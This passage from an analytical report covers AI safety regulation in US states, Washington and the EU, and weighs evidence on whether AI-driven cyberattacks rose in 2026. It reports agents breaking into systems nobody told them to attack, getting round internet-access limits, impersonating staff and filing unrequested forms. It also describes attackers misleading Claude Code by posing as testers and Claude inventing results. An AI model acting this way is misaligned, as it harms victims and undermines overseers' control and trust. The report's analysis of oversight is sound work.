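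| New York's RAISE Act | A state office | Safety framework; critical incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent auditors, once a year | Broadly similar to the other two states | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Serious incidents; documents and access to models on request | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
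| US federal framework | The federal government | Access to a model up to 30 days before release | Voluntary; ordered in June 2026 |
| White House accord | The company itself, its board and auditors | Nothing by law | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 |

#### The states

A safety framework is a document in which a company explains how it assesses and reduces the worst risks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, so a requirement to publish one changes little for companies like it. The requirement matters more for companies that would rather not write a framework, and it lets the state penalise a company that ignores its own.

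*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. These fines are small for companies of this size, which will probably worry more about bad publicity.

The deadlines for reporting incidents would have changed little this summer. OpenAI and Anthropic both went public within a week of discovering what their agents had done. New York's 72-hour deadline would have made Anthropic report sooner, but a deadline doesn't help until a company discovers an incident.

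California's definition of a critical safety incident may not cover the break-ins. Most of it concerns events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The break-ins hurt nobody and happened during hacking tests, so a company could plausibly argue that it had no duty to report them.

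SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly when they report a danger to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to deal with it. The law was not written to protect useful disclosures to private evaluators, such as Korbak's conversations with METR.

Illinois comes closest to giving outsiders a regular way to check what AI companies do internally. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the state's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor could check, for example, whether staff actually pause work after a severe alert. Annual audits are slow, however, since OpenAI's agents went from their first note to the Hugging Face attack in two months. The audits also don't begin until 2028, after the deadline for Hinton's "Chernobyl" forecast.

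#### Washington

The federal framework resembles Hinton's proposal in one way, by giving the government a look at a model before release. But companies take part voluntarily, and the June executive order behind the framework disclaims any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the framework amounts to licensing in practice. The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so companies may not feel free to refuse to take part.

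The public learns little, even if the government now learns a lot. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders can't tell which models officials tested or what they found.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts six companies and lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, noted that the accord creates no binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". That is close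 to the arrangement Hinton objects to. The accord may still be useful later, because legislators find it easier to require what companies have already agreed to do.

In his November essay, Amodei urges Congress to go further and pass a federal law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for frontier development generally. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he also insists that obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued if it fails to take reasonable care. Such lawsuits would help outsiders in a way the audit laws don't, because a victim can ask a court to make the company hand over its records.

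### Europe's first test

The EU has the strongest powers of any government in the table. The European Commission says developers must evaluate advanced models and assess their safeguards before putting them on the European market. The AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of annual turnover.

The EU's AI Office began using these powers in the autumn. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said such requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether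 models run in environments they can't break out of.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that these could open in December or be delayed until January. Officials also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

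An investigation might fail because the AI Act exempts research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but several lawyers doubt that the Act covers this. The exemption may apply to some models and not others, depending on whether each was already on sale in Europe at the time. It also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but legislators wrote that phrase with planned trials in mind, and it is unclear whether it applies to a test that accidentally affected real systems.

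The AI Office is also short of people. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff, and Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Even METR's investigators couldn't read all the transcripts from a single incident. The Commission is setting up another centre to evaluate models, including their hacking abilities, but does not expect it to be working until 2027.

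For now, outsiders can't reliably tell whether a company's safeguards work. They can judge an incident after a company or a victim reports it, but they have no independent way to find unreported ones. This makes it risky to compare companies by the number of incidents they disclose. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing old tests, and a company that never did such a review would have fewer to disclose.

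## Have AI-driven attacks increased since August 2026?

AI-run attacks have increased sharply since 2025, and the rise probably continued after Hinton spoke in August. AI-assisted attacks have probably increased too. There is too little evidence to tell whether attacks that nobody ordered have increased, because the successful break-ins that came to light in the autumn happened before his speech.

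Hinton gave no measure for his forecast. A single total for all AI-driven attacks would give one fraudulent email the same weight as hundreds of agents attacking a company, so it makes more sense to count each kind separately:

- AI-assisted: the number of damaging incidents in a fixed group of organisations, because nearly every attacker may soon use some AI
- AI-run: the number of separate operations in which AI did most of the work and at least one real victim suffered
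- Unordered: the number of attacks by agents on targets nobody gave them, dated by when they happened and not by when they became public

### Reported attacks by year

The security writer Daniel Miessler runs a database, *AI Hacking Incidents*, that lists 289 attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026. It includes an attack if a published report states that the attackers used AI or gives credible grounds to suspect they did.

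| Period | AI assisted a person | AI did attack work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| 2025 | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 98 | 79 | 177 |

Attacks in which AI carried out attack work rose from about 1.1 a month in 2025 to 7.5 a month in 2026. This category roughly matches AI-run attacks, although the AI was only semi-autonomous in most of them. Attacks in which AI only assisted a person rose much less, from 5.6 to 9.3 a month.

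Some of this growth probably reflects greater attention to AI attacks. Miessler warns that his database records what people noticed and wrote up, which may differ from what happened. He built it in the autumn of 2026, when AI attacks were already big news, and he may have found recent cases more easily than old ones. Only 57 of the 289 attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers. But a sevenfold rise is hard to explain by attention alone, especially since the assisted attacks, which drew the same attention, grew by only about two thirds.

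The yearly totals don't show whether the rise sped up after August. It is also too early for a fair comparison. Investigators often take months to publish their findings, so any count made in November would miss many of the autumn's attacks.

### AI-run attacks

The best-documented early case is the espionage campaign of September 2025, in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did 80–90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used the agent against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

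The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and exploiting it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People chose the targets and made the final decisions about what to steal.

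Claude also made things up, claiming to have passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It believed the campaign was the first documented large-scale attack carried out mostly by AI, but it could see only how people used its own models.

AI-run attacks spread well before Hinton's speech. *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), from the security company Check Point's research division, reports that ordinary criminals used Claude Code in campaigns lasting several weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted the methods of the 2025 campaign. A group linked to Russian espionage used AI agents to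 test whether security products could detect its malicious software and to rewrite the software until the products couldn't detect it. A criminal linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. They are good evidence of what attackers can do with AI, but not of how often attackers do it.

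The cases from after August support the same conclusion. Over a couple of weeks in October, a researcher watched one Chinese-speaking hacker break into the websites of more than 100 companies. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report, implies a cost of tens of dollars per victim. The spies of 2025 had far fewer successes, although their targets were probably much better defended than the average company website.

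Also in October, the security company TrendAI described three campaigns that used autonomous or AI-assisted attacks. One used 44 AI agents against targets in Japan, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). In November, Britain's NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks. Its report deserves more weight because the agency doesn't sell security products.

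In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) counted 154 free software packages that let AI agents carry out attacks. Fourteen had turned up in real attacks by 26 groups, and seven had links to confirmed breaches. Most of the packages have no known criminal use yet, though attackers may have used some without anyone noticing.

### AI-assisted attacks

AI-assisted attacks were already rising before Hinton's forecast. In February, Palmer (2026) reported in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* that the security company CrowdStrike had seen AI-enabled attacks nearly double in a year. The forecast could therefore come true if that trend continued.

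In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Most account holders used Claude to prepare attacks, and 69% used it to help develop tools, mainly malicious software. Only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network.

The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Requests for help with phishing became less common and requests for help finding accounts inside a network became more common, which suggests that attackers were moving beyond phishing. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. They also selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample may not represent all attackers.

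The most useful figures for the months since August come from the insurance broker Marsh, whose clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to The Express Tribune's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows* (2026). These figures include incidents that didn't involve AI. Meredith Schnur of Marsh attributed "a significant number" to AI but didn't say how many. If late May was typical and AI caused the whole increase, AI would account for 57 of the 105 incidents.

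A difference this large would almost never arise by chance if the incidents were independent, but they may not be. One breach at a supplier can affect many companies at once. Anthropic reported that a ShinyHunters affiliate stole data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software provider. Two fortnights are also a small sample. In addition, a cyber insurance broker benefits when companies worry about attacks.

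The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported on 3 December that AI-assisted attacks had risen 56% worldwide in 2026 (*Yapay zeka destekli siber saldırılar 2026'da küresel çapta yüzde 56 arttı*, 2026). That is a smaller rise than CrowdStrike's near doubling, but the difference may not reflect a slowdown because the two figures may rest on different definitions. Neither figure separates the months before August from the months after.

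In August, THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarised research released around the Black Hat security conference, which found that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods defenders already faced. This is more consistent with Hinton's claim that AI lowers the cost of attacks than with his claim that it makes them more inventive.

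### Unordered attacks

Reports of attacks that no person had ordered continued through the autumn, but most concerned the spring and early summer. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies AI behaviour, searched the public records of a website-scanning service. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that agents had used the service since at least March to get around limits on their internet access, and that they had also tried to hack three public data providers. Transluce linked at least some of this activity to OpenAI.

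| Whose agents | What they did | When | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Broke into three companies | May | 18 September |
| OpenAI | Attacked RubyGems, a public library of software | May to June | September |
| OpenAI, at least in part | Tried to hack three public data providers | May to June | 23 September |
| OpenAI | Broke into an Australian agency that held Medicare data | June | 23 September |
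| Possibly OpenAI | Tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange | September | 23 September |
| Agents in an outside firm's test | Probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff | October | By early December |

The known attacks since Hinton's speech have done much less damage than the earlier ones. Nolan (2026) reported in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that the attempts on the cryptocurrency exchange failed. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the agents reached no private data in any of the three events it describes from October.

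These results could mean that the companies' new safeguards are working, but serious break-ins often take months to become public. OpenAI told the Australian government about the June breach on 10 September. According to Willison, Google had known about its model's break-ins since July and disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal contacted the company. A serious October break-in might therefore not become public until early 2027.

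If OpenAI's agents were responsible for the activity in September, the stricter controls the company announced on 18 August may not have worked. Transluce noted that the agents it studied had ordinary data-retrieval tasks and turned to hacking when they couldn't get the data. If agents do this in everyday work, attacks that nobody ordered could increase just because people use more agents.

A good measure would therefore divide the number of attacks by the number of times agents ran. Anthropic's review of its tests found break-ins in about 43 runs per million, while the AI Security Institute's rate of unauthorised actions in July was nearly 2,000 times as high. But the two rates aren't comparable, because the institute also counted lesser misbehaviour and all its agents had internet access. Measuring a trend would require repeating the same test.

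Whether attacks have increased also depends on what counts as one. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a running list by the security blogger Paolo Passeri, covers incidents in which agents escaped a sandbox, exceeded their mandate or acted without authorisation. That could include Anthropic's agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website, though submitting forms is not a cyberattack.

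Failed attempts are harder to classify. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported two crude hacking attempts, one on a US Department of Education site and one on Canada's national archives. Both failed, and the researchers found no sign in their data that agents had obtained anything private. These attempts count as evidence of what agents try to do, but not as nasty attacks.

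### The Binance theft

In late October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. If AI did enough of the work for the theft to count as AI-driven, it is by far the most expensive such attack in this record.

Commentators gave very different answers. On 30 October, before Binance had published its findings, Eric Schiffer called the theft a sign of a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*). Three days later, Roberts (2026) wrote in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* that AI would soon make such thefts worse.

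Binance published its account of the hack on 3 November. The thieves had used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). Landymore (2026) blamed staff who had AI write software for them in the headline *Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the attack needed no AI apart from Binance's internal tool. He said the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did.

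The theft is best classified as a conventional one in which AI gave the thieves an extra way in. It was clearly not unordered, because people planned it for months. Binance's account doesn't make it AI-run either, since people did much of the work, including the interview. Even calling it AI-assisted is doubtful, because the AI tool the thieves used would have to have done a substantial part of the work, and Segal's account suggests that it didn't.

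AI still matters under Segal's argument, because a company that gives an AI tool access to its systems also gives intruders the chance to hijack that tool. Companies' own use of AI could therefore lead to nasty attacks too, a route that Hinton's argument leaves out. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance* reported that the exchange will nevertheless spend more on AI-enabled detection.

Including or excluding the Binance losses could determine the result of any measure based on money. If all other AI-driven attacks that autumn had cost $1 billion (an invented figure), including Binance would multiply the total by more than seven. It is safer to count attacks and report the Binance losses separately.

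### Why the count is uncertain

AI use is hard to prove from what attackers leave behind. Emily Jia of the security company ReliaQuest lists signs that AI may have helped write malicious code, such as repetitive explanatory comments and generic variable names. Human programmers write like this too, and an attacker can easily delete the comments. In 110 of the 289 entries in *AI Hacking Incidents*, AI use was inferred from this kind of evidence.

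The strongest evidence often comes from AI companies, because they can see what their customers ask for. But the companies can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own machines. If criminals switch to such models, confirmed cases could fall even as AI-driven attacks increase.

Sources also count incidents differently. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, treats Anthropic's whole study of 832 accounts as one event. The July incident at the AI Security Institute (AISI) could count as one event, ten test runs or 19 unauthorised actions, though AISI says the 19 actions were not separate incidents.

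In October, CBS News covered a report that linked AI to 84% of ransomware attacks, in which attackers lock a victim's files until the victim pays. "Linked" could mean that AI ran the whole attack or only translated the ransom note. Without an earlier figure based on the same definition, the 84% can't show a rise.

Many of these figures also come from companies that sell cybersecurity and profit from fear of attacks, including CrowdStrike, Check Point, ReliaQuest and TrendAI. Advania complains in *The rise of AI in cyber threats* that vendors increasingly market their products with poorly supported reports of AI attacks, although Advania is itself an IT services firm seeking customers. Anthropic's incentives are more mixed, because its reports advertise its vigilance but also show criminals using its product.

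Many victims don't report attacks, and some never notice them. New reporting laws will lead companies to disclose more incidents, which could look like an increase in attacks. If 1,000 incidents happen every year and the share that companies report rises from 20% to 30%, the number of reports would rise by 50%, from 200 to 300, even though the number of incidents stayed the same. New York's law takes effect in the middle of the period that matters for Hinton's forecast. It applies to AI developers, so it would mostly affect the count of attacks that no one ordered.

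### What would count against Hinton

Hinton didn't specify a kind of attack, so he would be right if there were "lots of nasty cyberattacks" of any one of the three kinds.

| Kind | Record by early December 2026 | Result by the end of 2027 that would count against him |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | Probable rise | A fixed group of insured organisations has no more incidents in the second half of 2027 than in the first half of 2026 |
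| AI-run | Rise | Fewer attacks in 2027 than in 2026, by the same rules of counting |
| Unordered | Too little to tell | No serious break-in from after August 2026 comes to light, despite the new reporting laws |

"Nasty" also needs a threshold, such as costing at least $10 million, exposing data on at least a million people or shutting down an essential service for a day. "Lots" could mean at least 12 such attacks in 2027 in which AI did a substantial part of the work. These numbers are arbitrary, but setting them now would prevent either side from adjusting them later.

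By this standard, some nasty attacks had happened before Hinton spoke. Anthropic reported that the ShinyHunters affiliates stole millions of payment card records from a technology provider and got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Hinton therefore deserves little credit for predicting such attacks. He would deserve more if their frequency rose well above the trend up to August.

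A final count should wait until about May 2028, because attacks from the last months of 2027 may not be disclosed until then. Google took four months to disclose its model's break-ins.
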